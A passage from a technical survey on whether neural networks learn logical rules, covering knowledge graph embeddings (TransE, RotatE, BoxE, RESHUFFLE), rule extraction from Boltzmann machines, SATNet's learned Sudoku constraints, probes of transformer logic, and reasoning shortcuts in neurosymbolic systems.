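Besides symmetry, the rules in the table are inversion ("parent of" implies "child of" in the other direction), hierarchy ("mother of" implies "parent of"), intersection (two relations between the same pair of entities imply a third) and path rules, in which a chain of relations from one entity to another implies a direct relation between them. Composition is a path rule with two steps, and transitivity is a composition in which all three relations are the same.

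| Model | Shape of a relation | Rules it can capture | Known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotatE | rotation | symmetry, inversion, composition | not hierarchy |
| BoxE | boxes | symmetry, inversion, hierarchy, intersection | not composition |
| ExpressivE | parallelograms | as BoxE, plus single path rules | no proof for sets of path rules |
| Octagon embeddings | octagons | as ExpressivE, plus sets of path rules in which no relation repeats | fail on some sets with repeats |
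| MuRE regions | sloping strips | as octagons, if entities stay within fixed bounds | transitivity only approximately |
| RESHUFFLE | ordering constraints | many sets of path rules, including some with repeats | not rules that require counting |

RotatE turns x by fixed angles and accepts points near the result. The argument about balls applies unchanged, because a rotation moves a ball without changing its size. RotatE therefore can't capture a non-trivial transitive relation either.

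The order of steps also makes no difference in TransE or RotatE, since adding vectors or angles in either order gives the same result. If "mother" followed by "brother" gives "uncle", then "brother" followed by "mother" gives "uncle" too. With one positive cutoff for all relations, even composition is inexact in these models, because the errors from two steps can add up to twice the cutoff.

BoxE gives each entity two vectors and compares the first vector of one entity with the second vector of the other. It therefore can't capture composition. In two steps from x to z through y, the first vector of x constrains the second vector of y, which constrains the first vector of z. The conclusion requires a link from the first vector of x to the second vector of z, and the premises provide none. Transitivity fails for the same reason, but a third step would reach the correct vector.

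Capturing several rules at once is harder than capturing each alone. For path rules in which no relation repeats, *Capturing Knowledge Graphs and Rules with Octagon Embeddings* (2024), an earlier paper by Charpenay and Schockaert, showed that octagons can do it. MuRE stretches each coordinate before shifting it, so each of its regions is a strip:

u<sup>−</sup> ≤ λy − x ≤ u<sup>+</sup>

Suppose a travel pass covers a ferry trip, a train trip, and a ferry trip followed by a train trip. If entities can be anywhere, the strips for "ferry" and "train" fit inside the strip for "covered" only if all three have the same slope, λ. The strip for a ferry trip followed by a train trip then has slope λ<sup>2</sup>, so it fits inside "covered" only if λ<sup>2</sup> = λ, which means λ is 0 or 1. In both cases, the pass must also cover a train trip followed by a ferry trip, which the three original rules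 don't imply.

Charpenay and Schockaert show that keeping entities within fixed bounds removes this problem for rules without repeated relations, but they say that MuRE regions can still capture transitivity only approximately. An example with entities on the line from 0 to 1 suggests why. A strip that accepts every step of size 0 to 1 is transitive, but it also relates each entity to itself. Requiring a minimum step of 0.1 avoids that but limits chains to ten steps.

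More flexible shapes can do better in principle. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018) found in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding* that convex regions, which have no dents or holes, can capture any set of path rules. But learning arbitrary convex regions in many dimensions isn't practical.

RESHUFFLE (Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert, 2024, *Differentiable Reasoning about Knowledge Graphs with Region-based Graph Neural Networks*) again uses an ordering. Each relation requires certain numbers in x to be no larger than certain numbers in y, which can be at different positions. Following one relation and then another chains these inequalities together, and the result now depends on which relation comes first.

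Pavlović and colleagues prove that this form can capture any set of two-step rules in which the second relation is never the conclusion of a rule. Unwanted facts can still hold by coincidence, but enough dimensions make this as unlikely as one wants. The theorem doesn't cover transitivity, because a transitivity rule has the same relation as its second step and its conclusion. Plain matching inequalities, as in order embeddings, can still make a relation transitive, but they would also relate every entity to itself.

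The result proved for arbitrary path rules is weaker. The model accepts everything that follows, and it is exact for conclusions that need up to a chosen number of steps. Beyond that number, it may also accept facts that don't follow.

### What training finds

Even when suitable vectors provably exist, training may not find them. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does by choosing rules, adding some of the rules' conclusions to real knowledge graphs, and holding back others for the test. They designed the false test examples to catch models that had learned a simpler, wrong rule, such as one that ignores one of two premises.

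All eight systems did worse here than on standard benchmarks, and composition was much harder for them than symmetry, inversion or hierarchy. TransE's results on symmetry depended on the graph. On Freebase, TransE scored 47.0 at separating true triples from false ones, where 50 is chance, while RotatE scored 86.8. On WordNet, TransE scored 98.8 and RotatE 99.1.

RotatE also did well on hierarchy, even though it can't capture it. Liu and colleagues suggest that it learned to treat the two relations in a hierarchy as identical. A model that did this would correctly infer "parent of" from "mother of", but it would also infer that every parent is a mother.

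A model can also express a rule exactly and still predict poorly. Charpenay and Schockaert generated random facts for two relations and added the conclusions of one composition rule. TransE can express that rule exactly at zero cutoff by making the third relation's vector the sum of the other two. Yet a version of TransE ranked the right answer first in only 1.5% of tests, compared with 25.2% for a version of MuRE, probably because the random facts don't fit translations even though the rule does.

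A variant with BoxE's crossed comparisons scored 11.5% on the same test. On another set, with a three-step rule and several symmetric relations, it scored 50.6%, slightly ahead of MuRE's 49.4%. These results fit the argument that crossed comparisons work for three steps but not for two.

BoxE provably can't capture the simplest path rules, but it had the best average ranking on Countries, a small graph about neighbouring countries and continents that researchers use to test symmetry and path rules.

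The widths that let one region fit inside another can make training harder. On a WordNet benchmark, ExpressivE scored 0.464 with trainable widths and 0.486 with all widths set to zero, on a scale where 1 means the right answer is always ranked first. Adding widths to MuRE lowered its score from 0.436 to 0.292. Charpenay and Schockaert warn that their proof for MuRE uses very small constants, which would be hard to learn.

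RESHUFFLE, by contrast, did better with strict constraints on its matrices. Pavlović and colleagues tested it on entities absent from training. On the smallest Freebase test, it ranked the right answer in the top ten of 51 candidates 74.7% of the time, but 30.4% of the time when they relaxed the constraints. The best system in the comparison, a neural network without RESHUFFLE's guarantees, reached 84.5%.

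### When one example becomes a law

The form of an energy function can make a rule impossible to represent or guarantee that it holds, whatever the training data. It can also turn a coincidence in the data into a rule. If TransE exactly fits a single example in which a is related to b by r<sub>1</sub>, b to c by r<sub>2</sub>, and a to c by r<sub>3</sub>, then r<sub>3</sub> = r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub>, and the same composition holds for every other entity in the graph.

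Kim and Kim (2026), in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding*, call this over-generalization and show that RotatE and several later models share it. They counted 5,873 composition patterns in a standard Freebase benchmark, and 26.3% of them had only one example. For some rare patterns, they compared the average energy of correct conclusions with that of the other conclusions the pattern would produce. The ratio was 0.927 for TransE and 0.921 for RotatE, where 1 would mean no difference.

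Their own model, PogRE, gives each relation a matrix that mixes all of an entity's coordinates, so one example constrains the matrices in only one direction. If an entity has d coordinates, it takes d + 1 independent examples to guarantee that a pattern holds everywhere. PogRE lowered the ratio to 0.869 and ranked missing facts better than the earlier models on most measures.

Kim and Kim acknowledge that this caution may keep their model from applying a rule that is always true but has few examples. On the WordNet benchmark, PogRE uses 1,000 coordinates, so the guarantee requires 1,001 examples, but no composition pattern in that graph has more than 100.

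## Looking for the rules inside trained networks

Most trained networks are too large for the kind of proof that works for TransE. One way to look for a rule in such a network is to extract formulas that imitate it and measure how often they agree with its output. Another is to trace the computation by changing parts of it and checking how the answer changes. The simplest is to test the network on problems of a form absent from its training data.

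All of these methods have limits. Extracted formulas can match the network on every tested input but differ from it on untested ones. An intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it computes. A network that handles several unfamiliar forms correctly may still fail on another.

### Rules from a Boltzmann machine

*Deep Logic Networks* (Tran and d'Avila Garcez, 2018) extracts one rule from each hidden unit of an RBM. Under the rule, the hidden unit is on if and only if certain literals are true, and each rule has a confidence value. The algorithm starts with a literal for every visible unit, negated if the unit's weight is negative. It sets the confidence to the average absolute value of the weights of the literals in the rule, then drops every literal whose weight has an absolute value of at most half the confidence. It repeats both steps until no more literals are dropped.

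Suppose a hidden unit h has weights of 4, −3.6 and 0.5 from x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>3</sub>. Their average size is 2.7, and x<sub>3</sub> drops out because its weight is less than half of that. The other two weights have an average size of 3.8 and are both larger than half of that, so they stay. The rule becomes "h if and only if x<sub>1</sub> and not x<sub>2</sub>", with confidence 3.8.

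They tried the method on an RBM with ten hidden units, trained on the four truth assignments that satisfy "x<sub>3</sub> is true if and only if exactly one of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> is true". The hand-built network encoded this same parity formula with four hidden units.

| Pattern in the rule | Logical model? | Confidence of each rule with this pattern |
|---|---|---|
| not x<sub>1</sub>, not x<sub>2</sub>, not x<sub>3</sub> | yes | 6.540, 4.868 |
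| not x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> | yes | 6.165, 1.677 |
| x<sub>1</sub>, not x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub> | yes | 2.970, 2.544, 2.481, 1.340 |
| x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, not x<sub>3</sub> | yes | 7.355 |
| not x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, not x<sub>3</sub> | no | 0.158 |

The network learned from examples alone and found the same four alternatives as the strict disjunctive normal form, with some duplicates and one very weak false pattern.

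The rules still don't determine what the network does, because the published algorithm leaves out the biases. A hidden unit with a weight of 1 from each of two inputs acts as "and" if its bias is −1.5 and as "or" if its bias is −0.5, yet the algorithm extracts the same rule from both. A network rebuilt from the ten rules with no biases would give the false valuation 010 a free energy of −16.6 and the logical model 000 a free energy of −6.9, so it would visit the false one thousands of times more often. This example needs the biases, which Tran and d'Avila Garcez say are easy to add.

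They also argue that an RBM reveals more than a classifier. Extraction from a network trained to predict x<sub>3</sub> might give "x<sub>3</sub> if and only if exactly one of x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>" but miss the corresponding rules for x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. Those three formulas are logically equivalent, so the first already implies the other two. But the classifier only predicts x<sub>3</sub>, so it has no behaviour in the other two directions for the formula to describe.

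### What the fidelity figures measure

Fidelity usually means how well extracted rules reproduce a network's behaviour. Tran and d'Avila Garcez measured it on deep belief networks, which stack RBMs so that the hidden layer of one serves as the visible layer of the next. Their method extracts rules layer by layer.

On a small DNA data set, Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained RBMs with three hidden units to recognise promoters, the sequences where the reading of a gene begins. The networks scored 90.67% on their training examples, and the extracted rules averaged 90% on test sets of ten sequences. Handwritten digits were harder, and rules extracted from 155 deep belief networks lost an average of 15.3% in accuracy compared with the networks. The loss fell to 9.3% when the researchers used the rules' accuracy, instead of the network's, to decide when to slow down training. They attribute the larger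 loss in accuracy on digits to the grey values of the pixels, and suggest that errors may build up from layer to layer.

These figures compare two accuracies and don't measure how often the network and its rules agree. If each gets 90 of 100 images right but they make their mistakes on different images, the accuracy gap is zero, yet they disagree on 20 images. Comparing accuracies is common elsewhere too. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) reports that earlier work on extracting rules from collections of decision trees compared predictive performance and neglected fidelity altogether. The paper also discusses internal fidelity, or whether the rules reach an answer in the same way as the model. This is much harder to assess, so researchers usually check instead whether the same inputs have the most influence on both.

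Tran and d'Avila Garcez also trained a separate classifier on the values that the rules produced for each digit image. It scored 98.53%, against 98.55% for one trained on the RBM's hidden units. This shows that the rules preserve useful information in far less memory, but it is weaker evidence that they represent the RBM faithfully, because the classifier could learn to compensate for whatever the extraction had distorted.

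*NN2Rules* (2022) achieves perfect fidelity by breaking a network down completely into a list of rules, so the two agree on every input. The list can be long, and keeping only some of the rules makes it easier to understand but less faithful. *ERIC* (2020) describes a similar trade-off for methods that turn continuous activity into discrete values, because the rounding loses information.

Tran and d'Avila Garcez's rules also involve rounding. To apply a rule, they add the values of its plain literals, subtract those of its negated literals and multiply the result by the rule's confidence, c. A rule is therefore a row of network weights in which every weight has been rounded to c, −c or 0. Digit classification still works fairly well after this rounding, but exact constraints may no longer hold.

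### SATNet

Wang, Donti and colleagues (2019), in *SATNet*, built a network layer that learns constraints from solved examples. Each proposition is a vector of length 1, and so is a special "truth direction". A proposition is true if its vector points in the truth direction and false if it points the opposite way. The layer clamps the vectors of the known propositions and adjusts the others to minimise

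E = Σ c<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub>

where v<sub>i</sub> · v<sub>j</sub> is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The numbers c<sub>ij</sub> come from a learned matrix S, which has one row for each clause. If the vectors had only one dimension, each would be 1 or −1, and E would be the energy of a Hopfield network.

With enough extra dimensions, updating one vector at a time provably reaches the lowest energy instead of getting stuck in a local minimum. However, the lowest-energy state may no longer correspond to any valuation. Suppose three propositions must all differ from one another, with every c<sub>ij</sub> equal to 1. The lowest energy any valuation can reach is −1, but three vectors at 120 degrees to each other reach −1.5. The layer then has to round each vector to true or false, which can introduce errors.

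During training, the layer skips the rounding and gives each unknown proposition a probability of being true, based on the angle between its vector and the truth direction. Training adjusts S to bring these probabilities closer to the correct answer. After training on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles, SATNet solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. A convolutional network, a design meant for images, solved 0.04%, or 15.1% when it was also told which cells to fill. Wang and colleagues also scrambled the input bits in the same way for every puzzle, so that neighbouring cells were no longer next to each other. SATNet again solved 98.3%, while both versions of the convolutional network fell to 0%.

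They concluded that SATNet can truly learn the logical relationships. The scrambling rules out the possibility that the network relied on the layout of the grid, but it doesn't show which constraints the network learned.

SATNet also learned to compute the parity of strings of 20 and 40 bits, with errors falling to zero within 20 passes through the data. An ordinary recurrent network never did much better than guessing. Part of the solution was built into SATNet's design. Wang and colleagues chained together copies of one layer, so each copy only had to learn the three-letter parity formula.

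### Reading SATNet's clauses

In SATNet's original formulation, each entry of S is 1 if a letter appears plain in a clause, −1 if it appears negated and 0 if it doesn't appear. Training produces decimals instead. In *Learning Reliable Logical Rules with SATNet*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) rounded the entries in their network, which solved 99.89% of 4 × 4 Sudoku test puzzles. They used every possible threshold and gave each resulting list of clauses to an exact solver, which solved no puzzles with any of them.

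In the opposite experiment, the correct clauses of 4 × 4 Sudoku were put into S by hand. SATNet then solved only 53.95% of the puzzles, much worse than it had done with clauses that made no sense.

This can happen with the parity formula. Its four clauses produce a matrix in which every c<sub>ij</sub> between different letters is 0, so all states have the same energy and the clauses have no effect. The three-unit network with only pairwise connections described earlier has the same limitation. SATNet avoids it by using auxiliary variables, which work like hidden units.

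Li and colleagues therefore switched from reading S to reading the pairwise numbers c<sub>ij</sub>, treating each as a reward or penalty for two letters having the same value. "P or Q" becomes a reward of w if P is true, a reward of w if Q is true, and a penalty of w if P and Q are equal. The total is w in all three logical models and −w when both letters are false. With P clamped at false, the total is higher when Q is true than when Q is false, which matches disjunctive syllogism.

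The result is a set of weighted formulas, much like the premises of penalty logic. An exact solver that used the formulas from the 4 × 4 network solved every test puzzle, including those that SATNet got wrong. Li and colleagues then checked all 85,632 puzzles that have one solution and no superfluous clue, and in each the correct grid was the single best assignment. The same holds for every 4 × 4 puzzle with one solution, since adding correct clues only rules out other assignments.

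For puzzles with several solutions, they established that the best assignments are always correct grids, but only after they added the rule that a cell holds at most one digit, so part of what they certified was written by hand. Neither result covers puzzles with no solution.

SATNet scored 88.3% on 9 × 9 Sudoku in this version, which did not force each cell to hold exactly one digit. The decoded formula had hundreds of thousands of clauses, too many for the solvers to verify it or find a counterexample in several hours. Li and colleagues could therefore only compare the network's wrong grids with the correct ones. The correct grid always scored better, so these mistakes came from the search, not the learned energy.

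The 4 × 4 result is the best evidence so far that an energy function fitted to data can be faithful, because it covers every puzzle of a clearly defined kind. But a person cannot read the rule "each digit appears once in each row" from SATNet's weights, as they could from He and Wu's list of forbidden pairs. A solver has to establish that the weights are equivalent to the rule.

### Forms that training left out

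Behavioural tests need no access to a network's weights. Researchers have run them most thoroughly on transformers, the design behind today's language models. These transformers are not energy-based, but it is just as hard to tell whether they have learned a rule or a substitute for it.

In 2022, Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, on small problems made of facts and if-then rules. It scored almost perfectly on new problems generated the same way, but much worse on problems of the same kind generated differently. They also proved that some setting of BERT's weights would solve all the problems exactly. BERT could therefore represent the reasoning, but it had learned statistical cues instead, such as the fact that a statement is more likely to be provable when a problem contains more rules.

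Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, used a task closer to what energy-based networks do. The network reads a formula with up to five letters and must produce a valuation that makes it true, much as a Hopfield network does when it settles. They trained small transformers on 800,000 examples, along with versions in which a recurrent or graph network reads the formula instead.

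They first had to correct an imbalance in the data. In an existing collection of formulas, the right-hand side was usually much longer than the left. Networks trained on it were at least 25 percentage points less accurate on the same formulas with the sides swapped, even though swapping them never changes the meaning of the connectives in question. With balanced data, the plain transformer solved 94% of new formulas.

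Langedijk and colleagues then removed one pattern at a time from the training data. To remove "not" directly before "or", for instance, they rewrote "not (a or b)" as "not a and not b". The training data still contained formulas with the same meaning and the same answers. The table gives some of the networks' answers to very simple formulas that contained the missing pattern.

| Missing pattern | Test formula | Network | Answer | Correct? |
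|---|---|---|---|---|
| not (... or ...) | not (a or b) | transformer with tree positions | a true, b false | no |
| not (... or ...) | not (e or c) | recurrent | e false, c left open | no |
| not (... and ...) | not (e and b) | plain transformer | e true, b true | no |
| not (... and ...) | not (e and b) | recurrent | e true, b false | yes |
| not (exactly one of ...) | not (exactly one of a, b) | both transformers | a true, b false | no |
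| not (exactly one of ...) | not (exactly one of a, b) | recurrent, graph | a true, b true | yes |

Several of these answers would be right if "not" were missing, and the plain transformer made this kind of mistake most often. Other gaps did much less harm. Networks that had never seen "not b" could still negate b, because they had learned to negate the other four letters. So the networks seem to learn "not" as a general rule for letters, but the transformers had to learn it separately for each connective.

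That gap matters for inference because a network has to handle "not (P or Q)" to test by refutation whether "P or Q" follows from some premises. Someone could rewrite the negation first, but then part of the logic is done outside the network. Fodor and Pylyshyn would have predicted failures like these, though perhaps not how well the networks combined most of the other patterns.

The largest of these networks had about 1.8 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a current language model. Nobody can remove every "not (... or ...)" from the training text of a commercial model, so Langedijk and colleagues suggest studying small networks as stand-ins for large ones. It is an open question whether small networks are good stand-ins.

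### Tracing a language model

With a large model, researchers can intervene on the computation instead. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines four open models: two sizes of Qwen3, one Llama and one Mistral. It mentions a similar 2024 study by Hong and colleagues that covered only simple chains of implications. That study found groups of attention heads (parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another) that locate a rule, move information, process it and select the answer.

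A typical prompt in the new study states that A is true and B is false, defines C as "not A or not B", and asks for the value of C. A second prompt makes B true, which changes the answer from true to false. Chen, Yan and colleagues use activation patching: they copy the internal activity at one word and one layer from the first run into the second and measure how far the answer moves back towards "true". They also use mean ablation, which replaces the output of part of the network with an average to remove the specific information it carried.

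Removing information about the facts did the most damage in the early layers, removing the formula in the middle layers, and removing the question in the late layers. The order stayed the same when the prompt put the formula before the facts. The study also sorted attention heads into types, including heads that attend back to the stated truth values. Disabling the top 64 of these in the larger Qwen3 model lowered the probability gap between the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while disabling heads outside the sorted types raised it by 0.04.

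This is good evidence that the Qwen3 models depend on particular heads. The results for the other two models are less clear. Llama's performance fell by about the same amount whichever type of head was disabled, and Mistral also did badly when heads outside these types were disabled.

The study also traces something narrower than its eleven "rules" suggest. They are laws such as De Morgan's, which turns "not (P and Q)" into "not P or not Q", and they don't include transitivity, disjunctive syllogism or resolution. Because the prompts state the truth values of the letters, the model only has to work out the value of a formula, as in one row of a truth table. It can find the value of "not A or not B" without using De Morgan's law. A test of disjunctive syllogism would have to state that "A or B" is true and A is false, and ask about B.

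The analysis covers only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. Llama and Mistral did so for between 35% and 40% of pairs. Coin flips would get both right 25% of the time, so much of the models' "successful reasoning" could be luck.

The biggest gap concerns the logical step itself. Attention heads move information between words, while MLP layers transform it at each word. Chen, Yan and colleagues can say when the MLP layers matter, but not whether those layers compute "and" or "or". The circuit they describe retrieves the facts and moves them to the right place, but what happens to them there is still unknown.

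Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn about this kind of gap in general. Information that a researcher can decode from a network may have no effect on its answers, and a component that does affect them may do so in several ways. They compare this with research on zebra finches, where briefly silencing one brain region stops the song because it also disturbs other regions, but permanently destroying that region causes only a temporary loss of song. Disabling an attention head can also make it look less important than it is, since later layers sometimes compensate.

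### Scores for individual rules

Average scores can hide large differences between rules. Chen, Yan and colleagues report the accuracy of both Qwen3 models (8 and 14 billion parameters) on each of the eleven laws. The table shows the percentages for five of them.

| Law | 8B, facts first | 14B, facts first | 8B, formula first | 14B, formula first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q" equals "Q and P" | 99.8 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 94.4 |
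| De Morgan | 80.4 | 100.0 | 80.9 | 100.0 |
| "not not P" equals P | 84.8 | 87.1 | 72.7 | 70.3 |
| "P or not P" is true | 98.7 | 86.1 | 72.9 | 51.4 |
| "P and not P" is false | 64.0 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 48.1 |

The last two laws should be the easiest, because the truth value of P doesn't affect the answer. Yet the larger model's score on "P or not P" falls from 86.1% to 51.4% when the formula comes before the facts, and neither model is reliable on "P and not P". If a model had these laws in a general form, its answers would not depend on the order of the prompt. Some of the errors may come from the second step that about half the prompts add. The models also had to answer in one word, without writing out their reasoning.

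*Non-Zero Radius* (Dong, Jamnik and Liò, 2026) cites an earlier biomedical study of Mistral, Gemma, Llama 3 and BioMistral models. Without worked examples in the prompt, the models averaged 70% on a generalised form of modus ponens (inferring Q from "if P then Q" and P), but only 23% on disjunctive syllogism. If the models were choosing between two answers, 23% is far worse than guessing and suggests a consistent mistake, such as rejecting valid conclusions. Changes in wording also affected the scores.

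The two inferences are the same in classical logic, because "if P then Q" means "not P or Q". A gap of 47 points between them is strong evidence that these models did not apply one rule to both. But all of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Frontier models from that year are much stronger and usually reason in writing before they answer, so these scores don't show whether frontier models have the same weakness.

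### Spheres instead of points

Dong and colleagues think the weakness goes back to the first mathematical neuron, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943. Its input is a list of numbers, which represents a single point in space. A point has no inside, so a concept represented as a point cannot contain another. They propose representing each concept as a sphere instead, and regard ordinary networks as the special case in which every radius is zero.

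The four kinds of statement in Aristotle's syllogisms then become relations between spheres. "All X are Y" means that the sphere for X lies inside the sphere for Y:

distance between centres + r<sub>X</sub> ≤ r<sub>Y</sub>

"No X are Y" means the spheres do not touch. "Some X are not Y" is the negation of "all X are Y", and "some X are Y" is the negation of "no X are Y". Transitivity holds automatically, because if one sphere is inside a second and the second is inside a third, the first is also inside the third.

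A sphere neural network tests an argument by trying to build a counterexample. For example, an argument might have the premises "some Greeks are rich" and "no philosophers are rich", and the conclusion "some Greeks are not philosophers". The network starts with three spheres in the same place and moves "rich" away from "philosophers" until they separate. It then puts "Greeks" inside "philosophers" to make the conclusion false. But this separates "Greeks" from "rich", which breaks the first premise, so the network reports that the argument is valid.

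Dong and colleagues say their procedure is guaranteed to find a suitable arrangement of spheres in one pass whenever one exists, so a failed search would prove that there is none, unlike in the Boltzmann machine with the ten party guests. The network needs no training data. The guarantee comes from a built-in map of how one relation between spheres can change into another.

That achievement doesn't show that points are the obstacle. An ordinary network can store a sphere in n dimensions as n + 1 numbers, with the radius as the extra one. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) also point out, in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, that simple neurons have been known since McCulloch and Pitts to be able to compute "and", "or" and "not". The hand-built Boltzmann machines can encode any propositional formula without spheres. Dong and colleagues compare a system with built-in logic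 to systems that had to learn theirs. Their argument is more convincing as a claim about learning from data, but they can't test that claim with a system that learns nothing.

The network's scope is also narrow, since it handles syllogisms but not yet disjunctive syllogism. The plan for adding it is to place the concepts on a circle, where the complement of an arc is another arc. "Everything is A or B" then means that the complement of A lies inside B. With three alternatives, the complement of A has to lie inside the union of B and C. That is no longer a relation between two arcs, so it is unclear how the scheme would extend to resolution with longer clauses.

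The logic also differs from classical logic. A sphere always contains at least its centre, so "all X are Y" implies "some X are Y". Aristotle accepted this inference, but classical logic rejects it because "all X are Y" is true when there are no X.

### When a match is enough

If a list of extracted rules agrees with a network on 10,000 randomly chosen valuations of 20 letters, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of all valuations. But 20 letters have over a million valuations, so this still allows around 300 disagreements. If the test inputs come from a data set instead, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the data. Li and colleagues avoided the problem in 4 × 4 Sudoku by covering every case, which is rarely possible.

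A high score is therefore good evidence of how a network behaves on typical inputs, and it supports predictions about the network's future answers as long as the inputs stay similar. It doesn't establish soundness or show whether the network would obey the rule in a new combination.

A partial circuit can show that an answer depends on the stated facts, which a score cannot, but only for the prompts that researchers traced. To show that a circuit carries out disjunctive syllogism, researchers would have to predict the effects of new interventions. With the premise "P or Q" held fixed, patching in "not Q" for "not P" should change the conclusion from Q to P. The same parts of the circuit should produce this change for any pair of statements, but not when "or" is replaced with "and". None of the experiments described here included all of these tests.

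A network may also have no classical rule to find. d'Avila Garcez and Odense note that rule extraction assumes that whatever a network has learned has a logical structure. Loo and colleagues asked language models to work out the meaning of invented words from labelled objects, where "wudsy" might mean "blue or small, but not both". The models matched human answers at least as well as the best earlier theory, which builds in logical operators, and made different predictions about which rules people infer. Loo and colleagues suggest that such models may use operators that only resemble "and", "or" and "not". If an operator behaved like "or" in 99 cases out of 100, an extracted rule that used "or" would get an excellent fidelity score but still be wrong about what the network does.

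## What faithful rules add to trust in a system's conclusions

An operator that behaves like "or" in 99 cases out of 100 is good enough for many purposes, but not for long arguments. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that all 50 are right is about 61%. A valid rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever the premises are about. Someone who knows that a system follows only valid rules can therefore rely on its inferences in cases that nobody has tested.

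Validity also makes mistakes easier to trace. If a faithful system reaches a false conclusion, at least one of its premises must be false. One can narrow the search by dropping premises one at a time, as long as the rest still entail the conclusion. At least one of the premises left must be false. With an unfaithful system, every premise might be true and the fault might lie anywhere in the weights.

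McArdle adds auditing as a third benefit. He worries that people rely on networks they can't interpret, and that a network trained on discriminatory records will repeat the discrimination. He wants methods that let people "faithfully and efficiently audit" networks and keep them under control, and he thinks RBMs may make this feasible.

Tran and colleagues want networks to guarantee correct reasoning, whereas others only measure it with benchmarks. They argue that users must be able to interpret and question an AI system, and intervene if necessary. They also expect formal reasoning to provide a way to measure how errors accumulate. If the rules are valid, a conclusion can be false only if some premise is false. So if each of 20 premises has at most a 1% chance of being false, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being false, however many steps the argument takes.

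All of this requires faithful inference, since a correct energy function doesn't help much if the search stops in the wrong state. It also requires true premises, which rules of inference can't supply.

### Valid rules on misread inputs

The encoding theorem assumes that someone has already fixed what each proposition means. In practice, another network often has to work out from an image or a text which propositions are true. For example, Tran and colleagues put a Logical Boltzmann Machine on top of image-processing networks to impose constraints such as safety requirements. The theorem covers only the Logical Boltzmann Machine in such a system.

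Another approach, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense call soft encoding, builds the rules into the training objective, so that training rewards outputs that satisfy them. This avoids the danger that training will erase a hand-built rule, but they warn that the network may satisfy the rules under an interpretation nobody intended. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. The system fits the training answers as well as possible but gives the concepts behind them the wrong meanings.

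Suppose a network labels images of the handwritten digits 0 to 3 and passes the labels to a fixed, correct rule for addition. Its training data contain only two pairs of images, 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, and give the sum of each pair, 3, but not the individual digits. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, use this example and count eight ways to give each of the four digits a different label and still get both sums right. The last column of the table shows the result of using each of the eight on a new problem, 1 + 3.

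| Label for 0 | Label for 1 | Label for 2 | Label for 3 | Answer to 1 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The addition is correct in every row, but only the first row reads the digits right. The last row also gets 1 + 3 right, because it swaps the two digits and that doesn't change the sum. All the answers are correct, and nobody has a reason to look for an error, until a new problem exposes the misreading.

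A few labels are enough to fix this. Labelling the 1 by hand reduces the eight readings to two, not four as Takemura and colleagues say, because the 2 must then get the label 2 and only the labels for 0 and 3 can still be swapped. Labelling one digit from each pair leaves only the correct reading. Better training pairs would also help. For example, two images of a 1, with the sum 2, would force the network to label a 1 correctly.

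For other rules, no amount of such data helps. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The rule treats the two conditions alike, so a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still stops whenever it should. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may also ignore pedestrians. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) states more generally that shortcuts can persist even when the rules are correct and complete and the training data cover every combination without errors. The data can't rule out a wrong reading that gives the same answer as the right one on every example.

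In an idealised setting, Marconato and colleagues show how to count the possible shortcuts by counting the readings that give the right answer on every training example. The count depends on the rules, the data, the training objective and the design of the network that reads the inputs, and changing any of these can reduce it. In the digit example, 16 readings fit the two sums if different digits may share a label. Requiring different labels leaves eight, and training on products as well as sums leaves four. They found no remedy that works widely, and methods that need no extra labels had clear limits. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes a newer remedy based on prototypes.

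One can also check for shortcuts before training, and Takemura and colleagues give an exact algorithm for doing so. But they prove that the problem is coNP-complete, like entailment, because ruling out shortcuts means excluding every alternative reading.

SATNet, the energy-based layer that learned Sudoku from examples, had a related problem. Wang and colleagues also gave it puzzles whose clues were images of handwritten digits, and it solved 63.2% of them. In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Oscar Chang and colleagues (2020) found that the training had leaked the labels of those images. Training compared the network's output with the whole solved grid, including the clue cells, which gave the image-reading part the correct digit for each image. When Chang and colleagues removed this information, SATNet solved none of the test puzzles.

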